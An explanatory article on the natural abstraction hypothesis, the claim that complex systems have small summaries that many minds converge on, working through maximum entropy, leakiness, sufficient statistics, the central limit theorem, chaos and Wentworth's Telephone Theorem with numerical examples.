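# The natural abstraction hypothesis: whether complex systems have small summaries that answer every question about their distribution

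## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis say?

A sealed box holding one mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. A complete description of the gas at one moment takes three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers in all. Very soon afterward, nearly everything that anyone can still predict about the gas follows from just three numbers: its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Collisions magnify small errors in the starting measurements until only the quantities that stay constant are predictable. Errors also grow quickly in pinball. Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces.

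The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that most complex systems, like the gas, have a small summary, or abstraction. This is a small set of values computed from the system that stands in for its full state. The same summary would serve many purposes, and many different minds would come to use it. The gas makes this last part plausible. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), argues in *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* that even a superintelligence would make the same predictions about such a gas as a human scientist, because its measurements would also have limited precision and intelligence can't recover digits that nobody measured.

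### Two versions

The idea goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who argued in 1985 that if an experiment gives the same result every time, whatever the experimenter didn't control must be irrelevant to that result. For example, refilling a box with gas gives the same pressure even though the molecules start in different places, so their exact starting positions must be irrelevant to the pressure. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Beren Millidge (2021) reversed this argument, reasoning that if most microscopic detail has no bearing on some large-scale regularity, then the few quantities that describe the regularity are a good abstraction of the detail.

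In Millidge's version of the hypothesis, an abstraction is only as good as its answers to the queries someone has in mind. A query is a question about a system, written as a function of its state or its probability distribution. A mass on a frictionless plane is a task-specific abstraction, made for a limited set of queries. It works well for questions about the mass's speed but is useless for questions about its temperature. Millidge argued, "on an intuitive basis", that many systems also have natural abstractions, which are the parameters of the system's maximum-entropy distribution (the most uncertain distribution that agrees with the known constraints). These parameters should answer every distributional query, meaning every query that depends only on the distribution and not on the state of one particular part. Distributional queries include the average speed of the molecules but not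 the current position of one marked molecule.

Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, from early 2020, described abstraction as keeping the information that matters to things far away and throwing out the rest. An astronomer plotting the path of the sun, for example, treats the other stars as points. *Public Static*, a few months later, started instead from the queries an abstraction can answer. A street map answers questions about routes and distances, but not about potholes. But if one may choose the queries after looking at the map, and chooses exactly those it answers, then anything counts as an abstraction of anything else. Wentworth avoided this problem by using distance to fix the queries as all the questions one could ask about things far away. Two things are far apart in his sense when many noisy variables lie between them. The noise wipes out the fine detail, and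 the summary is the information that survives.

By August 2020, in *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth was calling "tree" a natural abstraction to explain why neural networks of quite different designs develop a simple internal marker for trees. He stated the full hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), published in April 2021, two months before Millidge's paper. The hypothesis is that, for most physical systems, the information relevant "far away" takes far fewer numbers to express than the system itself. It also holds that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same ones.

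The two versions agree about the gas, and in both of them noise destroys detail, but they are different claims. For example, the state of one memory cell in a computer may determine whether the screen shows a 7 or an 8. A summary that answers only distributional queries may leave out that state, since it is a fact about one particular part. But the state matters to anyone reading the screen, so a summary of what is relevant far away has to keep it. What is relevant also depends on how far away the observer is. In Millidge's illustration, the average energy of the gas is little use for describing what happens around a single molecule, sufficient for a scientist standing by the box, and irrelevant to an alien in another galaxy, who needs only such things as the mass and brightness of the Milky Way.

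### Probability and information

A few ideas from probability theory make all this exact, and a die and some coins are enough to explain them. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome: 1/6 to each face, for a fair die. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

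Suppose we know only that a loaded die's rolls average 4.5, where a fair die's would average 3.5. Many distributions fit. The maximum-entropy distribution is the one among them with the highest entropy, so it adds no assumption beyond the known average. Here it makes each face about 1.45 times as likely as the face below, rising from 5 percent for a one to 35 percent for a six. If the die follows this distribution, the single number 1.45 is enough to answer any distributional query about it, but not to tell what a particular roll was. For example, two rolls will total more than ten about 29 percent of the time, against 8 percent for a fair die.

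If the die does not follow the distribution, some of the answers will be wrong. Leakiness is the name for how far the answers that a summary gives differ from the true ones, and Millidge generally measures it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the cost in bits of believing a distribution *q* when the truth is *p*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

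It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Someone who mistakes the nine-in-ten coin for a fair one loses 0.53 bits per toss, and someone who makes the opposite mistake loses 0.74, so the order of *p* and *q* matters.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. Learning that a fair die shows an even number reduces the entropy of the face from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so the parity and the face have 1 bit of mutual information. Information can also be entirely about the relation between two things. In an example from *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator*, Wentworth tosses two coins in secret and announces that they match. The audience learns one bit about the pair and nothing about either coin. He thinks something similar happens to knowledge of the gas. It survives as relations between the leading digits of the molecules'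 positions and much later digits, which nobody can measure, so it doesn't help predict anything large.

A friend has two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that does so 10 percent of the time. She picks one at random, without showing which, and tosses it repeatedly. Heads on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the second from 50 to 82 percent, so the tosses are not independent. For someone who knows which coin it is, the first toss doesn't change the probability of heads on the second, so the tosses are independent given the coin. The identity of the coin is a latent variable, which means it explains the observations but is not observed directly. For a known number of tosses, the count of heads is a sufficient statistic for the coin because it contains all the information the tosses give about which coin it is, and their order adds nothing.

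In *Public Static*, Wentworth requires that the low-level details of far-apart parts of a system be independent given their summaries, just as the tosses are independent given the hidden coin. Two people who each watch a different hundred tosses will also both end up knowing which coin it was. Wentworth and David Lorell later study this kind of agreement in *Natural Latents*, where they ask when two observers who make the same predictions must also have corresponding latent variables.

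### Several claims under one name

Wentworth split his hypothesis into three parts: abstractability (small summaries exist), human-compatibility (they are the ones people use) and convergence (many kinds of mind learn them). Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of his programme, divided it more finely. They treated the claim that the universe allows good abstractions as background and added two hypotheses. The first, universality, is that many cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions. The second proposes a mathematical definition of those abstractions as functions of redundant information, meaning information that could be read off from many different parts of a system. A person can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

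A mind could conceivably succeed without using any of the small summaries available in its world. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described a system that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out, with what looks like pure noise in the middle. Its behaviour could still be optimal. Good performance alone therefore cannot explain why minds converge, and Wentworth expects part of the explanation to be selection for strategies that still work when the data change a little.

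Summaries can also be useful without being unique. A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed calling the two ideas the "useful abstraction hypothesis" and the "unique abstraction hypothesis", and pointed out that only the second would guarantee that people and an AI system share their concepts. Another commenter gave the example of navigation, where traditional Polynesian and Western methods both get boats to land but use different concepts. Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its bearing against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had great trouble with bird's-eye charts.

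People can lack a concept for a useful abstraction, and they can have concepts that a summary of the world would leave out. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, though it is about as useful as any abstraction. The concept of justice may depend so heavily on inherited human social instincts that no summary of the outside world would contain it. Neither case is evidence against the existence of small summaries.

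Within universality, the weakest claim is that most cognitive systems draw on the same fairly small pool of information. Different minds might track a gear's angle, speed, mass or temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it. Chan and colleagues point out that this could be true even if there were no crisp concepts. One mind might track the speed $\omega$ and the temperature $T$, while another tracks only the mixture $a\omega + bT$. Varying $a$ and $b$ smoothly gives an endless family of slightly different abstractions, all drawn from the same pool. Ruling this out requires the further claim that the set of abstractions in actual use is roughly discrete, and includes speed and temperature but not arbitrary blends of them.

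Wentworth's main argument for discreteness is that children learn words quickly. There are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ possible rules for sorting images of a million bits each into apples and non-apples, and finding the right rule by elimination would take about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labelled examples, but a baby needs only one or two. This is strong evidence that people start from a short list of candidate meanings, but much weaker evidence that the list comes from the world, since people could also have inherited it from common ancestors. At least as of 2023, the mathematics did not establish discreteness either. It defined all the redundant information in a system at once and, as Chan and colleagues noted, gave no way to divide it into separate concepts.

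Even a discrete list would not ensure mutual understanding, because two minds could use different entries. Islanders near the equator, for example, may never form the concept of snow. A further claim is that general-purpose minds, human or artificial, can learn any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant to them, as the islanders would after seeing snow a few times. If that claim is false, an advanced AI system might think entirely in natural abstractions that no person could grasp. One possible reason is that the summaries are too large. Replying to comments on his 2021 post, Wentworth gave the DNA that trees have in common as an example of a summary that would not fit in a human brain. He added that people can still refer to such a summary and reason about its properties without holding it in their heads. There is no settled definition of which minds the claim covers. Wentworth's working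 answer in 2023 was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", and it is a separate claim that this description fits both humans and machine-learning models.

Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) introduced the redundancy proposal. Its first example is a pair of human genomes, where the redundant information is whatever one could work out about either genome from the other. A gear's speed of rotation is also redundant, because one can work it out from the atoms in any small patch of the gear. The proposal has content only if most information is not redundant. Chan and colleagues list this as a separate claim, along with Wentworth's explanation that physical influences travel locally and pick up noise along the way.

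The redundancy proposal could be wrong even if all minds converged perfectly on the same concepts. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with two particles that are always close together, either both on the left or both on the right. If the particles are described by their two positions, the information about which side they are on is redundant, because either position determines it. But physicists just as often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. Then only the centre of mass determines the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Every observer might have the concept "which side" whichever description is used, but the definition would count it as an abstraction only under the first.

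The proposal also has the opposite problem, because it is only about how much information a mind has, not the form of that information. Chan and colleagues consider a one-way permutation, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. A scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so a mind that stored the world in scrambled form would count as having the same abstractions as everyone else, even though nobody could read them.

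## How does a summary for every question differ from one made for a task?

Millidge's theory lets us calculate how well a summary answers a given set of queries. For example, the adults in a town might have an average height of 170 centimetres, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 10 centimetres, and someone who has never visited might know only these two numbers.

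The full state of the system is a long list of numbers $x$, here everyone's height, with a probability distribution $p(x)$. For simplicity, we assume the heights are independent draws from one distribution, so $p$ only has to describe the height of one randomly chosen adult. The summary $a$ is a much shorter list, here (170, 10).

A function $m$ turns the summary back into a full distribution by picking the maximum-entropy distribution that agrees with it. If each number in $a$ is the average of some function $f_i(x)$ of the state, the result always has the same form:

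$$m(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the $\lambda_i$ are chosen so that the averages match the given values. Knowing the mean and standard deviation amounts to knowing the averages of $x$ and $x^2$, and the result is the normal distribution, or bell curve. The result depends on which functions are averaged as well as on the numbers. If the 10 were the average distance from 170 instead of the standard deviation, $m$ would return a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. It puts 6.8 percent of adults above 190 centimetres, compared with 2.3 percent for the normal distribution.

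A query $Q$ takes a distribution and returns a distribution over answers. Leakiness compares the answer from the real system with the answer from the reconstructed one, and the score for a whole query set is an average, weighted by how much each query matters:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,Q(p(x))\,\|\,Q(m(a))\,\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i p(Q_i)\,\mathcal{L}_{Q_i}$$

If the heights really are normally distributed, $m(a)$ equals $p$ and the two numbers are enough to answer every question about the distribution exactly. For example, 2.3 percent of adults are taller than 190 centimetres, and the taller of two adults picked at random is 175.6 centimetres tall on average.

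Now suppose the town consists of two equally large groups, with normally distributed heights centred on 161 and 179 centimetres, each with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 19. The overall mean is still 170, and the overall variance is 19 + 9² = 100, so the standard deviation is still 10. The summary and every answer computed from it are the same as before, but some of the answers are now wrong. The leaks below are in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

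| Query about an adult picked at random | True answer | Answer from the summary | Leakiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taller than 170 cm? | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Taller than 190 cm? | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.014 |
| Between 165 and 175 cm? | 18% | 38% | 0.099 |
| What is the whole distribution? | two peaks | one peak | 0.19 |

If the query set is the three yes-or-no questions, equally weighted, the summary leaks 0.038 nats on average. It leaks at most 0.19 nats, the figure in the last row, on any question about a single randomly chosen adult, because processing two distributions in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart.

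"How tall is person 17?" is not a distributional query. Even in the town with normal heights, the summary contains only a mean of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10. If person 17 is 183 centimetres tall, to the nearest centimetre, the summary gave that height a probability of 1.7 percent, and the leak is 4.1 nats.

Millidge calls an abstraction perfect if it has zero leakiness on its query set. The pair (170, 10) is perfect in both towns if the only query is whether someone is taller than 170. Any summary is trivially perfect for a query that returns the same answer whatever the input. A universally perfect abstraction has zero leakiness on every possible query about the distribution, which requires $p(x)$ and $m(a)$ to be identical. The pair is universally perfect only in the town with normally distributed heights.

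The last row of the table is what Millidge calls the reconstruction query, $Q(p(x)) = p(x)$. Suppose a statistician has a sample of heights $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and wants the summary that leaks least on this query. The entropy of the sample doesn't depend on $a$, so it drops out, and what remains is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(x)\,\|\,m(a)\,\big] = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln m(a)(x_i)$$

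This is maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Millidge concludes that classical statistics is the special case of abstraction in which the only query is to reproduce the data. It is also the hardest case, because no other query requires keeping more information about $x$.

The best summary can be different when the set of questions is easier. For example, a builder in the two-group town may only need to know what share of people are taller than a 190-centimetre door frame. The pair (170, 7.25) gives the right answer, 0.3 percent, even though it is wrong about how much heights vary. Millidge expects evolved minds to contain many such summaries, tuned to the questions that matter for survival but misleading as descriptions of the world.

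He also proposed training neural networks directly on leakiness, with many queries at once, but ran no experiments. The likely obstacle is computing $m(a)$, which is simple for a bell curve but can be very hard for less familiar constraints. He suggested avoiding this computation by learning a single function that takes the summary and gives the answer, without rebuilding the system first.

### Summaries made for a task

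In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek studied how to compress a variable $X$ when only its information about some other variable $Y$ matters. The compressed version $\tilde{X}$ minimises

$$I[\tilde{X};X] - \beta\, I[\tilde{X};Y]$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The first term penalises remembering $X$, and the second rewards being able to predict $Y$. As Shalizi and Crutchfield explain in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, compression is all that matters when $\beta$ is close to zero, and prediction is all that matters when it is very large. There is no correct value in between, so the method gives a range of summaries, from crude to detailed.

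Suppose $X$ is one adult's height to the nearest centimetre and $Y$ is whether that adult has to duck under the door frame. In the town with normally distributed heights, $X$ has about 5.4 bits of entropy. A summary that records only whether $X$ is over 190 has 0.16 bits and predicts $Y$ perfectly. It is useless to a tailor, who would have to choose a different $Y$ and start again. The bottleneck also summarises each person separately, whereas (170, 10) summarises the whole town. Millidge's theory allows both kinds of summary, but his claim about natural abstractions concerns the numbers that describe the whole distribution.

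Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, similarly uses summaries that depend on the task. A state abstraction groups the states of the program's environment, and the program treats each group as a single state. David Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines each type of state abstraction by a condition that two states must meet to share a group.

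The loosest condition for grouping two states is that they have the same best action. If a driver loses one point for every minute it takes to get home, a junction five minutes from home and one fifty minutes away can share a group, as long as turning left is best at both. Knowing the group is enough to choose the turn, but not to predict the arrival time.

A stricter condition, $Q^*$-irrelevance, requires the two states to agree on the value of every action:

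$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the group that state $s$ belongs to, $a$ is now an action, not a summary, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible. Two junctions can share a group if, at both, turning left gets you home in 20 minutes and turning right gets you home in 30. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still finds the best actions when given only these groups, provided it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) applied this to robot manipulation, where the same system without any abstraction quickly ran out of memory.

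The strictest condition, model-irrelevance, lets two states share a group only if each action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probabilities of reaching each next group. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) places it at the fine end of the hierarchy. If turning left at the first junction leads to a 5-minute road and then a 15-minute one, and turning left at the second leads to the same roads in the opposite order, the junctions now belong in different groups. This summary can answer any question about the rewards of any plan, so it is the closest in the hierarchy to a universal summary. But it leaves out the colour of the houses along the road, so a driver who earned points for photographing red houses would need a new summary.

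A summary needs more detail to answer a larger set of questions. Millidge's natural abstraction would be an exception, because a few numbers are supposed to be enough to answer every question about a system's distribution.

### One constraint is always enough

A universally perfect summary exists only if the true distribution is already the maximum-entropy distribution for some set of constraints. Every distribution meets this condition. For any density $p$, if the only constraint is the average value of $\log p(x)$, the general form of $m(a)$ becomes $\exp(-\lambda \log p(x))/Z$, and setting $\lambda = -1$ and $Z = 1$ gives $p$.

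For the two-group town, the average of $\log p(x)$ is −3.53 nats. This one number is a universally perfect summary of a town that a mean and a standard deviation could not describe. But it doesn't shorten the description of the town, because the function $\log p$ already contains both groups' centres and variances.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi mentions this trick in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) and adds that it usually produces the wrong family of distributions. Suppose the groups in a neighbouring town are centred on 158 and 182. Changing the single number for the first town can make its two peaks sharper or flatter, but can't move them to these new centres. The neighbouring town therefore needs a new function as well as a new number. The mean and standard deviation, by contrast, work for every town where heights are normally distributed.

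The claim that a few parameters are enough is therefore informative about the world only if the allowed constraint functions are fixed before anyone looks at the distribution. Wentworth found the same problem with queries, since any map is a good one if the queries are chosen after seeing it. His *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022) limits the constraint functions to sums of local terms, each involving only a few neighbouring parts of the system. This helps but isn't enough, because when each part depends directly on only a few others, $\log p$ is itself a sum of local terms, so the trick still works. The terms also need to be simple and the same for many systems, as the energies of individual molecules are.

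Shalizi also objects that nothing in logic or probability theory requires a distribution's averages to match the observed values. When a distribution has two peaks, its average can be a very untypical value. In the two-group town, heights near the average of 170 are only about a quarter as common as heights near 161 or 179. In some models of random networks, almost no actual network is near the average.

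He also argues that maximum entropy suits physicists better than data analysts. A physicist studying a gas starts with only a few bulk measurements. A data analyst with a full set of measurements can safely reduce them to a histogram, but any further reduction assumes that the discarded details don't matter. A plot of the heights in the two-group town would have shown two peaks, leaving no reason to keep only the mean and standard deviation.

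### When a few statistics are enough

Millidge supports the link between small summaries and maximum entropy with the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, which dates from the 1930s. The theorem is about exponential families, which are sets of distributions whose densities have the form

$$f(x\,|\,\theta) = C(\theta)\,h(x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\theta_j T_j(x)\Big)$$

This is the maximum-entropy form again, apart from the fixed factor $h(x)$. Members of the family share the functions $T_j$ and differ only in the parameters $\theta_j$. The normal distributions are an exponential family with $T_1 = x$ and $T_2 = x^2$. For any exponential family, the $k$ totals $\sum_i T_j(x_i)$ are a sufficient statistic. Someone surveying normally distributed heights can therefore keep just the sum of the heights and the sum of their squares, however large the sample is.

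The theorem runs in the other direction. If a sample of $n$ observations has a sufficient statistic of only $k$ numbers, with $k$ smaller than $n$, then the distributions must be an exponential family with at most $k$ functions $T_j$. Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, gives conditions under which this is true for observations that are single numbers:

- Every density in the family is positive on the same unbroken interval and zero outside it.
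- The densities are continuous and, if $k$ is more than 1, have bounded derivatives, except perhaps at a few points.
- The sufficient statistic is a continuous function of the data.

The uniform distributions show why the interval has to be the same for every parameter value. Suppose buses leave exactly $\theta$ minutes apart and a passenger arrives at random times, so that each wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $\theta$. The longest wait so far is a sufficient statistic for $\theta$, however many waits the passenger records. Yet the uniform distributions are not an exponential family, and the theorem doesn't apply to them because the interval from 0 to $\theta$ changes with $\theta$. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys left this condition out of his book *Theory of Probability*, although he had already discussed the uniform case.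 Wentworth also left it out of *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, until a reader supplied a counterexample like the bus one.

Without continuity, counting the numbers in a statistic would be meaningless, because any amount of data could be packed into one number. For example, alternating the digits of 0.25 and 0.71 gives 0.2751, from which both can be recovered.

The uniform distributions are also a counterexample to one step in Millidge's argument, where he treats "exponential" and "maximum-entropy" as the same thing. A uniform distribution is the maximum-entropy distribution for anyone who knows only the limits of the interval, and it has a one-number summary, but it doesn't belong to an exponential family.

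A more serious difficulty is that the theorem is about summaries of data, while the hypothesis is about summaries of distributions. If a town is made up of two equally large groups whose heights have the same variance, three numbers (the two centres and the variance) answer every question about its distribution of heights. But the possible distributions for such towns don't form an exponential family, so by the theorem no continuous statistic with fewer than 1,000 numbers can preserve everything that the heights of 1,000 people reveal about the centres and the variance. A system can therefore have a very small summary even when the data needed to learn that summary can't be compressed without loss.

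Wentworth extended the theorem beyond repeated draws from one distribution. Suppose scientists estimate some physical constants from 1,000 independent experiments, all of different designs, and five numbers capture all the information the results contain about the constants. Then all but at most five of the experiments must follow the exponential form. A similar result holds when the observations influence one another, as long as each directly affects only a few others, though observations directly linked to an exception can then be exceptions too. Leon Lang later gave a formal proof in *Natural Abstractions*.

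Wentworth took this as a reason to expect most abstractions to have roughly the exponential form. But both his theorem and the original assume that a small summary exists. They describe what a system with such a summary must look like and give no reason to think that such systems are common.

### Scoring how abstractable a system is

Millidge also proposed a way to measure how close any distribution comes to having a small universal summary. The first step is to write the distribution as a weighted mixture of normal distributions:

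$$p(x) = \sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(x;\mu_i,\sigma_i)$$

There are usually many such mixtures, and the score $\mathcal{A}$ is the lowest entropy that the weights $\pi_i$ have in any of them. A low score means the distribution is easy to summarise. The town with normal heights needs only one component, with a weight of 1, so its score is zero. The two-group town needs two components with equal weights, so its score is 1 bit.

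At the other extreme, every point gets its own infinitely narrow component, and Millidge gives the entropy of the distribution itself as the score. For a continuous quantity, this maximum keeps rising as measurements get more precise. In the two-group town, it is 5.1 bits for heights measured to the centimetre and 8.4 bits for heights measured to the millimetre.

The score measures only the uncertainty about which component an adult belongs to. It leaves out the components' means and standard deviations, which a summary also has to contain. A distribution with one dominant component and a thousand tiny ones could score close to zero, even though describing it exactly would take thousands of numbers.

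The choice of components is a larger problem. Millidge uses normal distributions "without loss of generality", but the choice can change the score completely. The waiting times for the bus score zero if the components are uniform distributions. If the components are normal, no finite mixture can reproduce the sharp cut-off at $\theta$, and closer approximations need a growing number of narrow components near the edge. The two-group town also scores zero if the two-group distribution is an allowed component. This is another form of the trick with $\log p$.

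Millidge compares his score to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. That length also depends on an arbitrary choice, the programming language, but switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. The score has no such limit on how much it can change with the choice of components. It is informative about the world only if the list of components comes from somewhere other than the distribution being measured, just as the maximum-entropy summary needs an independent list of constraints. Millidge suggests that the constraints come from the way a system's parts interact, which preserves a few quantities, such as total energy, and scrambles the rest.

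## Why would a system with many parts have a small summary?

Suppose 1,000 people start with ten coins each. Every second, a random player gives one coin to another random player, or does nothing if they have none. In the long run, about 9 percent of the players have no coins and about 6 percent have 30 or more. This result depends on the total number of coins, not on who starts with them. It would be the same if one person had started with all 10,000, though it would take much longer to reach. Each transfer is as likely as its reverse, so every way of dividing the coins ends up equally likely. In nearly all of those divisions, the holdings follow the maximum-entropy distribution for an average of ten.

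Millidge expects the same thing in many systems whose parts interact. The average of ten is enough to answer questions about how the players' holdings are distributed, although it doesn't reveal who is rich. If the players had started with different amounts and sat in 500 closed rooms, two to a room, each room's total would stay constant and the summary would need 500 numbers. A small summary therefore requires interactions that scramble most of the detail but keep only a few quantities constant. The theoretical arguments explain the scrambling much better than they explain why so few quantities stay constant.

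### Adding up small influences

Addition is the best-understood kind of scrambling. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities is approximately normally distributed, whatever their individual distributions, as long as their variances are finite and none of them dominates the total. The means and variances add up, and other features of the shape fade. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, falls with the square root of the number of terms. The wait for one radioactive decay has a skewness of 2. The skewness is 0.2 for the total of 100 such waits and 0.02 for the total of 10,000, so the mean and variance describe the larger total almost completely.

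In *The Common Patterns of Nature*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2009) extended this idea to other ways of combining random quantities. He argued that when a process combines many small influences and preserves only certain information, the result tends toward the maximum-entropy distribution constrained by that information. This is a normal distribution if the process preserves only the mean and variance, an exponential distribution if it preserves only the mean, and a power law if it preserves only the geometric mean.

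For example, a machine might break as soon as any one of its 100 parts breaks, with each part equally likely to fail at any time in the next 100 years. The machine's lifetime is very close to an exponential distribution, even though the lifetime of a single part is nothing like one. The machine has a 36.6 percent chance of lasting a year, and an exponential distribution with an average of one year gives 36.8 percent.

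For power laws, Frank describes Herbert Simon's 1955 model of word frequencies. A text grows one word at a time. Each addition is a new word with probability $p$, and otherwise it repeats an earlier word, with common words the most likely to recur. In the long run, the number of words that occur $x$ times is proportional to

$$x^{-\left[1+1/(1-p)\right]}$$

If one addition in ten is a new word, about 4.3 times as many words occur 20 times as occur 40 times. The ratio is the same for 200 and 400 times, and it depends only on the number $p$.

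Frank also asks which other processes would produce the same pattern. Usually many would, and this is why the summary can be small. If changing the details of the parts doesn't change the pattern, a description of the pattern can omit those details. But this also means that a familiar pattern is weak evidence of which process produced it.

The central limit theorem has precise conditions and a proof, but Frank calls his mathematics informal, and his principle gives no general way to tell in advance what a process preserves. Suppose the parts of the machine wear out, so that each part has a $t^2/100$ chance of having failed by year $t$. Only 1.7 percent of these machines last two years, compared with 10 percent for an exponential distribution with the same average. The machine still depends on 100 small influences, but the mean is no longer the right constraint. We can find a constraint that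 fits the new pattern, but only by studying how the parts fail or looking at the pattern itself.

Frank later made a similar criticism of the maximum-entropy approach. In *The Price equation program* (2018), he wrote that "the constraints simply describe the patterns in the data" and give no sense of how the patterns arise. He had by then moved to an approach based on invariance, meaning the changes that leave a pattern the same. *Invariance in ecological pattern* (2019) treats maximum entropy as a special case of this approach. For example, suppose a player's darts scatter equally in every direction around the target, and the horizontal error is independent of the vertical one. The distribution $p$ of each error must then satisfy

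$$p(x)\,p(y) = g(x^2+y^2)$$

for some function $g$. The only smooth solutions have the form $p(x) \propto e^{-\lambda x^2}$, which is a normal distribution with one unknown number, $\lambda$. Here the form of the summary comes from a symmetry of the throws, and nobody needs to look at where the darts landed to find it.

Symmetry is also the reason for conservation laws. By Noether's theorem, every continuous symmetry of the laws of physics has a matching conserved quantity. Energy, for example, is conserved because the laws don't change over time. Millidge traces the small summary of a gas to this fact. Molecules exchange energy in collisions much as the players exchange coins. Each extra coin makes a holding 10/11 as likely, and each extra unit of energy makes a molecule's state less likely by a constant factor. Few such symmetries apply to a box of gas, so few quantities are conserved.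 This explains well why the gas has a small summary, but it doesn't cover most of the things people have concepts for, such as forests, since no symmetry of physics keeps the number of trees in a forest constant.

Millidge extends the argument to other systems by relying on uncertainty and distance. The uncertainty can be real randomness or just the observer's ignorance, since interactions spread both through the system in the same way. Distance, in space or time, allows many interactions between the system and the observer. Each one adds noise and mixes in more parts, which has an effect like taking a larger sample. Millidge also suggests that whole distributions can act as the parts of a higher-level process, which then settles into a distribution with a few parameters. He calls all this "simply an intuitive sketch" and leaves open whether the higher-level distributions stay simple.

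The sketch can fail when a single influence is too large to average out. In the two-group town, many small influences may determine height within each group, but group membership shifts the average by 18 centimetres. That is about four times the standard deviation within a group, so the town's height distribution has two peaks however many small influences there are.

### Chaos in the gas

The coin game is random by design, but the details of a gas become unpredictable even if its molecules follow exact laws, because collisions magnify measurement errors. Better measurements help very little. If each collision magnified errors fivefold, like a bounce in the pinball example, instruments a million times more precise would extend the forecast by fewer than nine collisions. A molecule of ordinary air collides billions of times a second, so the gain would be about a nanosecond.

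After that, the best possible prediction is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which is the maximum-entropy distribution of the molecules' velocities for a given total energy. In *The Plan* (2025), an update on his research programme, Wentworth calls this a "territory-first" argument because it is mostly about the gas and hardly at all about the mind observing it. The territory-first part of his programme looks for properties of physical systems that make particular summaries suitable. A separate "mind-first" part looks inside trained neural networks for structures that different networks share.

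Chaos explains why the details are lost, but it isn't enough to explain why only three numbers remain. The gas must also pass through all the states that its energy allows, quickly enough to have settled by the time we want to predict. The Earth's atmosphere is a chaotic gas too, but sunlight keeps it from settling. The size of the useful summary also depends on how far ahead the prediction is. Forecasters need millions of numbers to predict tomorrow's weather, but for a particular day next year they can do little better than the usual climate for that date.

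### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is an attempt to describe what information survives in any system, whether or not it resembles a gas. It is named after the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. By the end of a long line the words are usually unrecognisable, though a player might still guess how long the original message was.

Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ the later versions, with each version depending only on the one before it. Such a sequence is a Markov chain. Passing a message on can't add information about the original, so

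$$I(M_0;M_1) \ge I(M_0;M_2) \ge I(M_0;M_3) \ge \dots \ge 0$$

If the first of these numbers is finite, the sequence must approach some limit, because it can never rise and can't go below zero. Far along the chain, each step therefore loses almost nothing. The loss at one step is

$$I(M_0;M_n) - I(M_0;M_{n+1}) = I(M_0;M_n\,|\,M_{n+1})$$

The right-hand side is how much $M_n$ would add for someone who already knows $M_{n+1}$. If it is zero, that person learns nothing more about the original from $M_n$. Someone who starts with $M_n$ never learns anything more from $M_{n+1}$, so both people must assign the same probabilities to the possible originals:

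$$P(M_0\,|\,M_n) = P(M_0\,|\,M_{n+1})$$

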